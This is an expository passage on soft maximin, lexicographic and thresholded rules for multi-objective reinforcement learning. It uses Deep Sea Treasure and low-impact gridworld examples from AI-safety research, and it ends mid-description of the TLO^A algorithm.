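# Soft maximin and loss-averse objectives for agents with conflicting values

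## Rules for choosing when objectives conflict

Soft maximin is a family of rules for choosing between options when no option is best in every respect. A soft maximin rule gives extra weight to whichever objective is doing worst, without ignoring the others. It lies between the older rules of adding all the scores together and considering only the lowest one. AI safety researchers became interested in it because an agent that serves people usually has several demands to meet, and if the designer simply adds them up, a large success on one can outweigh a disaster on another. Planners who allocate public services face much the same problem, and so do philosophers who are unsure which moral theory is right.

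An *objective vector* lists the scores, one per objective, that an action or a whole course of behaviour receives. If an action by a delivery robot earns 10 points for speed and loses 3 for damage, its vector is (10, −3). One vector is clearly better than another, or Pareto dominates it, when it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The options that no other option dominates make up the *Pareto front*. Among these options, a higher score on one objective means a lower score on another, so choosing between them requires a further rule.

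### Where the conflicts come from

Some conflicts arise between people, as when every resident wants a supermarket nearby but the city can open only a few. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) describes the effects of the two obvious rules for choosing sites. Minimizing the average distance tends to leave some residents many miles from any shop. Minimizing the longest distance protects those residents but doesn't account for how far everyone else has to travel. Each resident's distance is in effect a separate objective, so a large city has a very long vector of objectives.

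Conflicts also arise among one person's values. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) begin with bodily needs, such as water, where a shortage matters more and more as it gets worse. They think something similar plausibly holds for safety, belonging and esteem. They also doubt that anyone can set a precise exchange rate between values, so they prefer to avoid a very bad result on any of them.

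Doing a task can also conflict with avoiding side effects. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that runs into a vase and destroys it. If the robot uses a single score, an engineer who checks the option of swerving may find only that it would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate scores, the engineer can see that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. People can then debate whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or whether the estimate was right and such a small risk was worth taking. In research on agents meant to have a low impact on their surroundings, the score for doing the job is the *primary objective* and the score for avoiding side effects is the *alignment objective*.

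In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) examined ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks proposed for constraining AI systems, which differ considerably but all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They accepted that each framework can be written as a utility function, but argued that the standard approach, in which the agent maximises the expected value of one number, supports such decisions poorly. They proposed that the agent instead keep a vector of utilities and apply a non-linear rule to it when acting.

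Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) make the claim more cautiously in a later overview, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They write that a separate reward for each aspect of alignment may help to produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get with a single reward. They add that an objective can represent a value, such as personal freedom, or a stakeholder. Their caution seems right, because the first half of the 2018 argument does not establish the second. Someone could agree that law, ethics and safety all matter and still add them up with fixed weights. Justifying a more elaborate method therefore requires showing what fixed weights cannot do.

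### Reinforcement learning with several rewards

Many of the experiments on these rules use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The program, called the agent, is at each moment in some state. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Its *policy* is its way of behaving: for every state, the policy fixes the probability of each action. The value of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

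V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. An agent with one objective and accurate Q-values can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

When there are several objectives, each step produces a list of rewards, and the values and Q-values become lists too, so it is no longer clear which option is highest. The usual remedy is a *utility function*, which the agent applies to the scores before comparing options, to turn each list into a single number. Hayes and colleagues require only that raising one score without lowering another never makes the result worse.

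The curve applies to the accumulated totals, not to the reward at each step. This causes problems for standard learning algorithms, which rely on the total being a plain sum over steps. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that with a non-linear curve an agent may need to keep a record of its past rewards as well as the current state.

### The rules, worked through on one example

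Suppose an agent has three actions, scored first on the primary objective and then on the alignment objective:

A = (10, −3), B = (4, 0), C = (1, 1)

A does the job very well but causes some damage. B does the job fairly well and causes no damage. C hardly does the job but leaves things slightly better than before. None of the three dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front.

**The weighted sum.** Linear scalarisation, as the technical literature calls it, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

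w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With both weights equal to 1, the totals are 7, 4 and 2, and the agent chooses A. A designer who dislikes this can change the weights. B wins if the primary objective has between a quarter and a third of the total weight, and C wins if it has less than a quarter. For any choice of weights, the rate of exchange between the objectives is the same at every score. With equal weights, one more point of work exactly offsets one more point of damage, whether the damage score falls from 5 to 4 or from −30 to −31.

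**Maximin.** The agent takes the option whose lowest score, min(x₁, …, xₙ), is highest. The lowest scores of A, B and C are −3, 0 and 1, so it takes C. It would still take C if A scored a million on the primary objective. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, mention worst-case guarantees as a use for the rule, and the philosopher John Rawls made it famous as a standard for judging how a society treats its worst-off members. Maximin can rate two options equal even when one is clearly better. A fourth action, D = (1, 6), would be as good as C on one objective and far better on the other, but maximin would rate them equal because both have a lowest score of 1.

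**Leximin** breaks the ties that maximin leaves. It sorts each option's scores from lowest to highest, x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, and compares options on x₍₁₎ first, then on x₍₂₎ if they tie, and so on. C and D have the same lowest score, but D wins because its second-lowest score is 6 and C's is 1. The lowest scores of A, B and C all differ, so among those three leximin chooses C, as maximin does.

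The word "leximin" is used for two different rules in this literature. Economists and philosophers normally mean the rule that starts by sorting each option's scores. Smith and colleagues mean a rule that puts the objectives in a fixed order, optimises the first, and uses the second only to separate options that tie on the first. Skalse and Abate call this fixed-order rule LexMax. It gives A if the primary objective comes first and C if the alignment objective does. Leximin in the usual sense also gives C, but LexMax does so because C has the best alignment score, regardless of C's lowest score. Changing the order of the objectives doesn't change the answer under the usual leximin rule, because it sorts the scores first.

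**Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO).** A fixed order is severe, because the lower objective matters only when two options tie exactly on the higher one. TLO creates more ties. The designer sets a threshold t on the higher-ranked objective and treats any score above t as if it were t. If the alignment objective x₂ comes first, the agent compares

min(x₂, t), and then, among options that tie, x₁

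With t = 0, the capped alignment scores are −3, 0 and 0. A is eliminated, B and C tie, and B wins by 4 to 1 on the primary objective. Skalse and Abate define a nearly identical rule, ConSat, which differs only when two options miss the threshold by the same amount. ConSat leaves them tied, while TLO compares them on the next objective. Smith and colleagues also describe a version with a threshold on every objective, in which the agent tries to reach all the thresholds before it maximises anything beyond them. This brings the rule closer to maximin.

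The agent's choice depends on the threshold t. If t is −3 or lower, all three actions pass and the agent takes A. If t is above −3 and at most 0, it takes B. If t is above 0, B falls short and the agent takes C. The choice therefore changes abruptly at certain thresholds and stays the same between them.

**Exponential soft maximin.** The smooth alternative uses a single formula, with a parameter β greater than 0:

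M_β(x) = −(1/β) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−βxᵢ)]

The term exp(−βxᵢ) turns each score into a penalty, which is large for a low score and close to zero for a high one. The formula averages the penalties, then takes the logarithm and multiplies by −1/β to return the average to the scale of the original scores. For action A at β = 0.1, the score of 10 becomes a penalty of exp(−1) = 0.368 and the score of −3 becomes exp(0.3) = 1.350. The average is 0.859, its logarithm is −0.152, and dividing by −0.1 gives 1.52. The damage pulls this result well below A's ordinary mean of 3.5, though not as far as the minimum of −3.

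| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 7 | 4 | 2 | A |
| Maximin | −3 | 0 | 1 | C |
| TLO, threshold 0 on the second objective | misses threshold | 4 | 1 | B |
| Soft maximin, β = 0.01 | 3.29 | 1.98 | 1.00 | A |
| Soft maximin, β = 0.1 | 1.52 | 1.80 | 1.00 | B |
| Soft maximin, β = 1 | −2.31 | 0.67 | 1.00 | C |

The same formula can therefore select A, B or C, depending on β. The choice switches from A to B at a β of about 0.08 and from B to C at about 0.61. C's value is the same at every β because its two scores are equal.

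### What β does

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same formula with the sign of the parameter reversed (their ω is −β). They named it mellowmax and applied it to the values of different actions, where the highest value is usually the one of interest. The same mathematics applies to scores on different objectives. The usual name for such a parameter is *inverse temperature*, which *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) uses for this formula among others. Low β corresponds to high temperature, which evens out the differences between objectives.

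As β goes to 0, both the logarithm and the β that divides it go to 0, so one needs L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces each by its derivative. The result is

Σ xᵢ exp(−βxᵢ) / Σ exp(−βxᵢ)

This is a weighted average of the scores. When β reaches 0 every weight is the same, and the expression is the ordinary mean.

For large β, let m be the lowest score and take exp(−βm) out of the sum as a common factor. Each remaining term is exp(−β(xᵢ − m)). A term equals 1 if its objective is at the minimum, and otherwise it shrinks towards 0. If W objectives share the lowest score, the sum tends to W and the whole formula behaves like

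m + (ln n − ln W)/β

The second part vanishes as β grows, which leaves the minimum. The same steps show that M_β is never below the minimum and never more than (ln n)/β above it. With two objectives and β = 1, the gap is at most 0.69. A nearly reaches this bound, with M_β at −2.31 and a minimum of −3.

Between the extremes, soft maximin behaves like a weighted sum whose weights depend on the scores. The weight on objective i is the value of a small improvement in xᵢ, which Asadi and Littman's derivative gives as exp(−βxᵢ) divided by the sum of such terms over all objectives. For action A, the alignment objective has 53% of the weight at β = 0.01, 79% at β = 0.1, and nearly all of it at β = 1. If the agent could repair some of the damage that A does, the weight would shift back towards the primary objective as the repairs went on.

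This matters most when there are more than two objectives. Horton and colleagues list the *principle of transfers* among the requirements for a measure of fairness. Under this principle, the measure should improve when a fixed amount passes from someone better off to someone worse off and nothing else changes. For example, if three people have scores of (0, 2, 10), moving 3 points from the third to the second gives (0, 5, 7). The sum stays at 12 and the minimum stays at 0, but soft maximin at β = 0.1 rises from 3.16 to 3.55. Maximin misses the second person's improvement because it depends only on the lowest score, whereas soft maximin counts it.

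A drawback of the formula is that it needs all the scores on a common scale, because it compares penalties across objectives. A value of β is also meaningful only relative to the units of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying β by ten. Maximin needs a common scale too, because it has to identify the lowest score across objectives. TLO does not, because it compares alignment scores only with alignment scores and primary scores only with primary scores. This is a serious advantage for a designer who has no idea how to convert broken vases into minutes of work, although setting TLO's threshold also requires judgement.

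### Why a single reward is not enough

Designers usually give a learning agent a single reward, but most of these rules cannot be reproduced that way. Skalse and Abate proved that if a single reward, depending only on the current state and action, ranks every policy in the same order as a given rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Maximin, the fixed ranking and the threshold rule do not match any weighted sum except in degenerate cases, for instance when the same objective is lowest under every policy. Outside such cases, soft maximin cannot be reproduced by a single reward either, because its formula is not equivalent to a weighted sum.

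The reason is easiest to see for maximin. If an agent can repeatedly collect one unit of either the first reward or the second, the right choice depends on which total is lower so far. A reward that depends only on the current state and action doesn't include that information.

The theorem's importance depends on what a reward is required to do. Skalse and Abate also show that a single reward can always make one particular policy come out best, provided that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They hold to a stricter test, that the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly, because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. Moreover, a designer can hardly build a reward around the best policy before knowing what that policy is.

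Harsanyi published a related, well-known theorem in welfare economics in 1955. If the preferences of every individual and of the group follow expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever each member has the same expected utility from both, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Anyone who applies maximin or soft maximin to people has to reject one of these assumptions.

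### Loss aversion and the shape of the curve

*Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, measured from a zero point. Smith and colleagues started from this principle, which they describe as a prominent feature of human behaviour. One of their utility functions applies the curve 1 − exp(−x) to each score and sums the results. This ranks options exactly as soft maximin does at β = 1, because the logarithm in the soft maximin formula preserves their order. Another of their curves, SFELLA, is exponential for losses and logarithmic for gains.

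The exponential curve maps a gain of 1 to 0.63 and a loss of 1 to −1.72, which is 2.7 times as large in magnitude. For a gain and a loss of size a, this ratio is exp(a), so it reaches 7.4 when a is 2. A very small loss therefore counts barely more than an equal gain, while a large loss counts far more.

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, along a curve that has a kink at that point and is steeper for losses than for gains. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles. A gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Because the exponent is below 1, the curve flattens as gains or losses grow, so the second hundred dollars of a loss hurts less than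 the first.

This difference can reverse a choice. Suppose one option puts a loss of 2 on a single objective, (−2, 0), and another spreads it over both, (−1, −1). The prospect-theory values add up to −4.14 for the first and −4.50 for the second, so the concentrated loss is preferred. With the exponential curve, the totals are −6.39 and −3.44, so the spread loss is preferred. Applied to several objectives, the human curve would tend to pile losses onto whichever objective was already doing worst, which is the opposite of maximin. Kahneman and Tversky were describing how people choose between gambles, not proposing a way to combine objectives. Findings about human loss aversion can therefore support treating losses and gains unequally, but they don't support a penalty that grows ever steeper. The point about worsening shortages of water is a better argument for that penalty.

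The zero point matters less in the exponential rule than the phrase "loss aversion" suggests. Adding 5 to every score of every option raises each M_β by exactly 5, so no choice changes. Asadi and Littman use this property to keep their computations from overflowing. But moving the zero of only one objective can change the choice. Subtracting 5 from the primary score of all three actions makes them (5, −3), (−1, 0) and (−4, 1), and the choice at β = 0.1 goes from B to A. A weighted sum would still choose the same action, since every total falls by the same amount. With soft maximin, an engineer who measures the primary task from a different baseline changes the agent's priorities, perhaps without meaning to.

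## Deep Sea Treasure: the compromises a weighted sum cannot reach

A designer could make a weighted sum select any of the actions A, B and C by changing the weights, but this is not always possible in other problems. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that scalarisation, the common technique of turning several rewards into one number, is fundamentally limited as a way of finding policies on the Pareto front. The usual illustration is Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021), Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues trace it to a 2011 paper by Vamplew and others.

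### The benchmark and its front

A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid 10 cells wide and 11 cells deep, and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Ten treasures lie on the seabed, and the more valuable ones are further away. Each step takes one point off the time objective. Reaching a treasure adds its value to the treasure objective and ends the trip. Nothing happens by chance. Cassimon and colleagues point out that the submarine can enter only 60 cells, so a basic learning program needs a table of only about 240 entries, one for each cell and move. The Pareto front is also easy to write down because it consists of the shortest route to each treasure, as *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains.

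| Steps | Treasure | Treasure − 6.833 × steps | Treasure in the convex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | −18.5 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | −31.2 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 5 | −42.8 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 8 | −46.7 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 16 | −45.5 | 16.1 |
| 13 | 24 | −64.8 | 19.6 |
| 14 | 50 | −45.7 | 20.3 |
| 17 | 74 | −42.2 | 22.4 |
| 19 | 124 | −5.8 | 23.7 |

Only the ratio of the two weights affects the agent's choice, so the weighted sum amounts to subtracting a fixed penalty, in treasure points, for each step. At a penalty of 6.833, the nearest and deepest treasures tie, and every other trip is more than 12 points behind them. If the penalty is lower, the longest trip gains most, so the deepest treasure scores highest. The nearest treasure scores highest if the penalty is higher, because the shortest trip loses least. Whatever the weights, the agent goes to one of these two extremes and never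 chooses the 50 points at 14 steps, which many people would think a sensible compromise.

Researchers call a front of this shape *concave*. If one plots treasure against steps and draws a straight line from the first trip to the last, the other eight trips lie below it. At 14 steps the line is at about 90, and the treasure there is worth only 50. On a *convex* front the trips in between lie above the line. (The words describe the region underneath the front, which is why a curve that bends upwards counts as concave.)

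The shape of the front depends on the treasure values. Several researchers have used the values in the last column, where the first extra steps add 3.75 points each and the last ones only 0.65. With these values, a weighted sum can reach every trip, though it reaches the 20.3 treasure only in a tie. If each step subtracts 0.9 points, for example, the agent goes for the 16.1 treasure, which totals 8.0, against 7.9 for the trips on either side. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a redesigned map because only two policies on the original are ever best under a weighted sum. The original map proves that a weighted sum can miss every compromise, but it isn't evidence of how often real problems have fronts with that shape.

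### What the other rules select

With the raw scores, maximin makes the agent take the nearest treasure. The time score is always negative and the treasure score never is, so time is always the lower score and the only one maximin considers. The designer therefore has to rescale the scores first. Suppose each objective runs from 0 for the worst of the ten trips to 1 for the best.

| Treasure | Time, rescaled | Treasure, rescaled | Time weights that select this trip under Chebyshev |
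|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | above 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| 24 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| 74 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| 124 | 0.00 | 1.00 | below 0.29 |

Maximin now selects the treasure worth 50, because the lower of its two scores, 0.28, is higher than the lower score of any other treasure in the table. But this result depends on the endpoints chosen for the scales. The original benchmark stops a trip after 1,000 steps. If the designer uses that limit as the worst possible time instead of 19 steps, all ten trips score above 0.98 on time, and maximin selects the deepest treasure.

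**Chebyshev scalarisation** measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point z, which has the best value of every objective at once. Here that would be 124 points of treasure after one step, which no trip achieves. The agent chooses the option that minimises

max over i of wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|

With equal weights on the rescaled scores, minimizing the largest weighted shortfall is the same as maximin, since the largest shortfall from 1 is 1 minus the lowest score. With unequal weights, it can reach all ten trips. To get a particular trip, the designer sets the weights so that its two weighted shortfalls are equal. Any other trip on the front is worse on one objective, so its largest weighted shortfall is bigger. The last column of the table gives the range of weights on time that selects each trip, with the rest of the weight on treasure. Some ranges are narrow, and a designer who tried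 weights in steps of 0.1 would miss the 24 treasure.

**An exponential sum** penalises each score by exp(−βx), as in the soft maximin formula. With equal weights on the rescaled scores, the two extreme trips tie for best when β is below about 1.42, and the 50 treasure wins when β is above that. The other seven trips never win with equal weights. To reach them, the designer must also weight the two penalties differently, and all of them are reachable only when β is above about 11. At β = 12, the agent takes the 24 treasure if the weight on the time penalty is between 5.6 and 7.4 times the weight on the treasure penalty. But at that β, a score of 0 carries about 160,000 times the penalty of a score of 1, so the rule is nearly as severe as maximin. Soft maximin can reach compromises that a weighted sum cannot, but on a front this concave it still misses most of them when β is small.

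Skalse and Abate define soft maximin slightly differently, as the average of the scores weighted by exp(−βx). This average can fall when a score improves, so an agent following it here could prefer a dominated option. At β = 3, for example, improving the scores from (0, 0.5) to (0, 1) lowers the average from 0.091 to 0.047, because the second score's weight shrinks faster than the score grows. The value of the logarithmic formula never falls when a score improves.

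### What learning agents find

Choosing from a finished table is easier than learning by trial and error. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained agents that kept a separate Q-value for each objective and combined those values at every step with either the weighted sum or the Chebyshev formula. They varied the weights in steps of 0.1 and averaged the results over 50 trials. Because the ideal point was unknown in advance, the Chebyshev agents used the best value seen so far on each objective plus a constant, τ, set to 4. The weighted-sum agents found two of the ten trips, and the Chebyshev agents found eight.

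Van Moffaert and colleagues also report that a Chebyshev agent with the weights fixed at 0.4 for time and 0.6 for treasure learned six different trips. They consider this an advantage because a user could choose among the six without retraining the agent. It could be a drawback for a designer who set those weights to get one particular compromise.

Shah and Jeewa re-examined the question in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (November 2025), using standard public software. They used 11 weight settings, 400,000 training steps and ten random seeds, and tested the agents every 1,000 steps. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which learns many undominated trade-offs in a single run and needs no weights. On the original front, the weighted sum again found only the two extremes, while Chebyshev found 3 trips and Pareto Q-learning found 9. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), one of the two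 comparison methods also found only the extremes.

Pareto Q-learning missed only the trip to the 24 treasure. This probably isn't a failure, although Shah and Jeewa count it as one. They discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, which makes the 24 treasure worth 6.78 with a time penalty of 7.46. After the same discounting, the 16 treasure is worth 6.89 with a penalty of 6.13, which is better on both counts. So the discounted front has only nine trips, and Pareto Q-learning found them all. The 2013 agents used the same discount factor and almost never went to the 24 treasure either. Discounting would explain this just as well as the spacing of the agents' weights, which Van Moffaert and colleagues blamed.

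The difference between Chebyshev's results is harder to explain. It found 8 trips in one study and 3 in the other, although both used the same discount factor, τ and spacing of weights. Part of the reason may be when the trips were counted, since Shah and Jeewa saw both kinds of scalarised agent find trips early in training and lose them later.

Another problem is that an agent following a non-linear rule such as Chebyshev may need a record of its past rewards, but the Chebyshev agents in both studies used only estimates of future reward. A submarine nine steps into its trip therefore took no account of those steps.

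In Shah and Jeewa's second experiment, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev. The agent in this environment, Four-Room, collects shapes of three kinds, each a separate objective, and nobody knows the true front. Across 64 settings of the weights, the weighted sum found 12 undominated solutions and Chebyshev found 9, according to the results table (the text gives 14 and 11). The weighted sum also had the higher hypervolume, a standard measure of how much of the space of possible scores a set of solutions covers, at 71 against 49. Its failure in Deep Sea Treasure is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a front of unknown shape.

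### What a single reward can express

A cleverer single reward can avoid these problems only to a limited extent, because Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that it must rank all policies the way some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Their proof starts by listing, for each policy, how often the agent takes each action in each state on average, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's value under any reward is then the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

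A rule that depends only on the time and treasure totals ranks two policies equal when their totals match, so a single reward that reproduces the rule must give them the same value. The possible lists vary freely enough that this can hold for every such pair only if the new reward's value is a weighted sum of the two totals.

If we plot each policy by its two scores and join the policies that a rule ranks equal, a weighted sum gives parallel straight lines, maximin gives lines with a right-angled corner, and soft maximin gives curves. A weighted sum therefore generally can't reproduce the ranking of either maximin or soft maximin. The raw scores in Deep Sea Treasure are one exception for maximin. The time score is always lower than the treasure score, so a reward for time alone gives the same ranking as maximin.

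The fixed-order rule, LexMax, also fails, though less obviously, because no single set of weights reproduces its ranking of every policy. When time comes first, a weighted sum with a penalty of 27 points per step ranks the ten trips in the table correctly, because no extra step adds more than 26 points. But the theorem covers every policy, including wasteful and random ones. A submarine that chooses between the nearest and the deepest treasure by coin toss takes 10 steps on average and collects an average of 62.5 points. Another wanders before taking the nearest treasure, averaging 9.99 steps and collecting 1 point. LexMax ranks the wanderer higher, and a weighted sum would need a penalty of more than 6,000 points per step to do the same. As the gap in time shrinks, the required penalty grows without limit.

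The theorem still allows a designer to choose a single reward that makes one particular trip the best. A reward of 100 for the 50 treasure and nothing for the others, minus 1 per step, gives that trip a total of 86 and every other trip a total below zero. But it also ranks the 124 treasure last of the ten, so an agent that never found the 50 treasure would learn to take the nearest one. Skalse and Abate suggest a better method for smooth rules such as soft maximin. A learning algorithm can calculate how the rule's value changes with the policy and use that to improve the policy directly, without a single reward that stands in for the rule.

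### The dispute over scalar reward

These limits matter in a larger argument about artificial general intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Its example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. In a rich enough environment, it might make tools, learn how nature forms pebbles and persuade people to help. The paper recognises that agents have several objectives, but replies that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

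Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, answer that weighted combinations restrict the solutions an agent can find. They add that a single reward fixes the weighting in advance, whereas an agent with separate rewards can learn about goals it might be given later. As evidence, they cite animals, which seem to have evolved many separate drives. The pebble collector alarms them because it closely resembles the thought experiment about an AI that single-mindedly makes paperclips. They would prefer an AI that learns a set of policies for different priorities, with an overseer who reviews the results and adjusts the choice of policy.

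Deep Sea Treasure supports the first of these points, but it doesn't refute the original hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent could develop. An agent trained on one reward might build several internal rewards and learn to balance them. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that supplying the separate rewards directly is more practical. They may well be right, but this is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

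Defenders of a single reward can also reply that the agent could be given a memory. In *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, Malerba and Mannion include the running total of every objective in what their agents observe. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in the utility of those totals. The changes add up to the utility of the final totals, so a single reward can reproduce even a sharply curved rule on each run. In Deep Sea Treasure, a step counter would be enough memory. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which holds the set of states fixed.

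But the designer still has to record time and treasure separately and choose a curve, which is most of what advocates of multi-objective methods ask for. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues accept that the user's final utility is a single number, but argue that it is sometimes impossible, undesirable or infeasible to write it down when the agent has to learn. On this view, much of the disagreement is about when to commit to a trade-off.

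### Randomising between the extremes

A defender of the weighted sum can also argue that the trips it misses aren't worth taking. Suppose the submarine goes to the deepest treasure with probability p and to the nearest one otherwise. On average it takes 1 + 18p steps and collects 1 + 123p points. With p = 13/18, that is 14 steps and almost 90 points, compared with 50 points for the 14-step trip. With a suitable p, randomizing in this way beats each of the eight intermediate trips on average.

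This is true well beyond one benchmark. *SURF* (2026) relies on hidden convexity, the result that choosing among policies is equivalent to choosing among occupancy measures. An occupancy measure lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, like the lists in Skalse and Abate's proof. Any mixture of two such lists is also the list of some policy, so the front of average scores has no hollows once the agent may randomise.

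The weighted sum still gives the agent no reason to randomise. At a weight of 6.833 the two extremes and all their mixtures score the same, and at any other weight one of the extremes scores highest, so the designer has to set p in some other way. Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises with any ordinary single reward. If a policy that mixes several actions is optimal under such a reward, each of those actions is also optimal on its own, so the mixture can't be the only optimal policy.

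The more serious objection is that the submarine never makes the average trip. With p = 13/18, it returns after one step with 1 point in 28% of runs and spends 19 steps in the other 72%. If the crew had air for 15 steps, the direct trip to the 50 treasure would always be safe, while the mixture would kill them in 72% of runs. Maximin's ranking of mixtures can depend on whether the agent applies the rule after averaging over runs (SER) or to each run before averaging (ESR). A fair coin toss between the extremes has average rescaled scores of 0.5 and 0.5, so under SER it beats the 50 treasure, whose lower score is 0.28. Under ESR the coin toss looks much worse, because every run scores 0 on one objective.

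Cassimon and colleagues give examples where each approach is appropriate. A traffic-light controller runs its policy many times and has to do well consistently, so its average performance matters. A search for the best neural network design may run only once, and its user cares about that one result. Repetition isn't quite enough to justify averaging, because gains in some runs must also be able to make up for losses in others. A thousand submarines could pool their treasure, but a crew that ran out of air wouldn't benefit from the other crews' shorter trips.

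## Breakable bottles: an agent with a safety threshold

Under thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO), an agent has to reach a threshold on one objective before it pursues the other. TLO therefore suits limits that the designer knows in advance, such as a submarine crew having air for 15 steps. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) applied it to a vaguer limit, on how much an agent may disturb its surroundings while doing a job. They tested it on four small gridworlds. In three of them, the quickest way to do the job is liable to leave lasting damage.

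### The four tasks

The agent receives a primary score, which falls by one point per time step and rises when the agent makes a delivery or reaches a goal. It also receives an alignment score, which depends on what it has disturbed. A third score, R*, represents what the designer wants and is hidden from the agent. R* equals the primary score minus a penalty for any damage that remains at the end. In the version that Smith and colleagues later ran, the tasks work as follows.

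In BreakableBottles, the agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It picks up bottles at one end, delivers them at the other for 25 points each, and finishes when it has delivered two. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one in each of the three cells in between, and a dropped bottle breaks. R* deducts 50 points for every bottle on the floor at the end. The agent should carry the bottles one at a time, which scores 36 points (50 for the bottles minus 14 for time). Carrying both at once saves eight steps, but the agent arrives with both intact only 73% of the time.

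UnbreakableBottles has the same layout, but the agent can pick up a bottle it has dropped. It should therefore take both bottles and retrieve any it drops. A rule that does well on both tasks is cautious only where the damage would be permanent.

In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will stay for good, or push it to the left, which takes longer but is reversible. R* deducts 25 points for every wall the box touches at the end, so it deducts 50 if the box is in the corner. The alignment objective scores every displacement of the box the same, so it favours pushing left only if the agent puts the box back afterwards.

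In Doors, the agent again has to reach a goal worth 50 points. It can take a corridor around some doors in 10 moves or go straight through them in 6. R* deducts 10 points for a door left open. The best plan is to go through the doors and close them on the way, which takes 8 moves.

### Rewarding changes in impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split a side-effect penalty into two parts: a baseline state, and a measure of how far the world has deviated from it. Vamplew and colleagues used the initial state as the baseline. Let Φ(s), the *potential* of state s, be minus its distance from the initial state. In the bottle tasks, Φ is 0 when the floor is clear and −1 when a bottle lies on it. At each step, the alignment reward is the change in potential:

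r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Dropping a bottle therefore earns −1 and picking it up again earns +1. Over a whole run with no discounting, as in these tasks, the intermediate terms cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Since Φ(s₀) is 0, the total depends only on the state in which the agent leaves the world. In Doors, the potential-based reward therefore gives no net penalty for opening a door and then closing it. If the agent instead lost a point for every step on which a door stood open, it would lose points for going through even if it closed the door behind it. The agent also can't gain reward by making a mess and cleaning it up, because every +1 has to follow a −1.

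Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalties for side effects can give an agent a reason to prevent all irreversible changes, including those that other agents make. If a person opened a door halfway through the run, using the initial state as the baseline would reward the agent for shutting it. The four gridworlds can't reveal this weakness in the choice of baseline because nothing in them moves except the agent and the objects it handles.

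### How the agent chooses

The version of TLO that Vamplew and colleagues call TLO^A puts the threshold t on the alignment objective. The agent keeps separate Q-values for alignment and for the primary task, and at each step it does the following:

1. Now and then it explores, trying an action that its current estimates wouldn't select.
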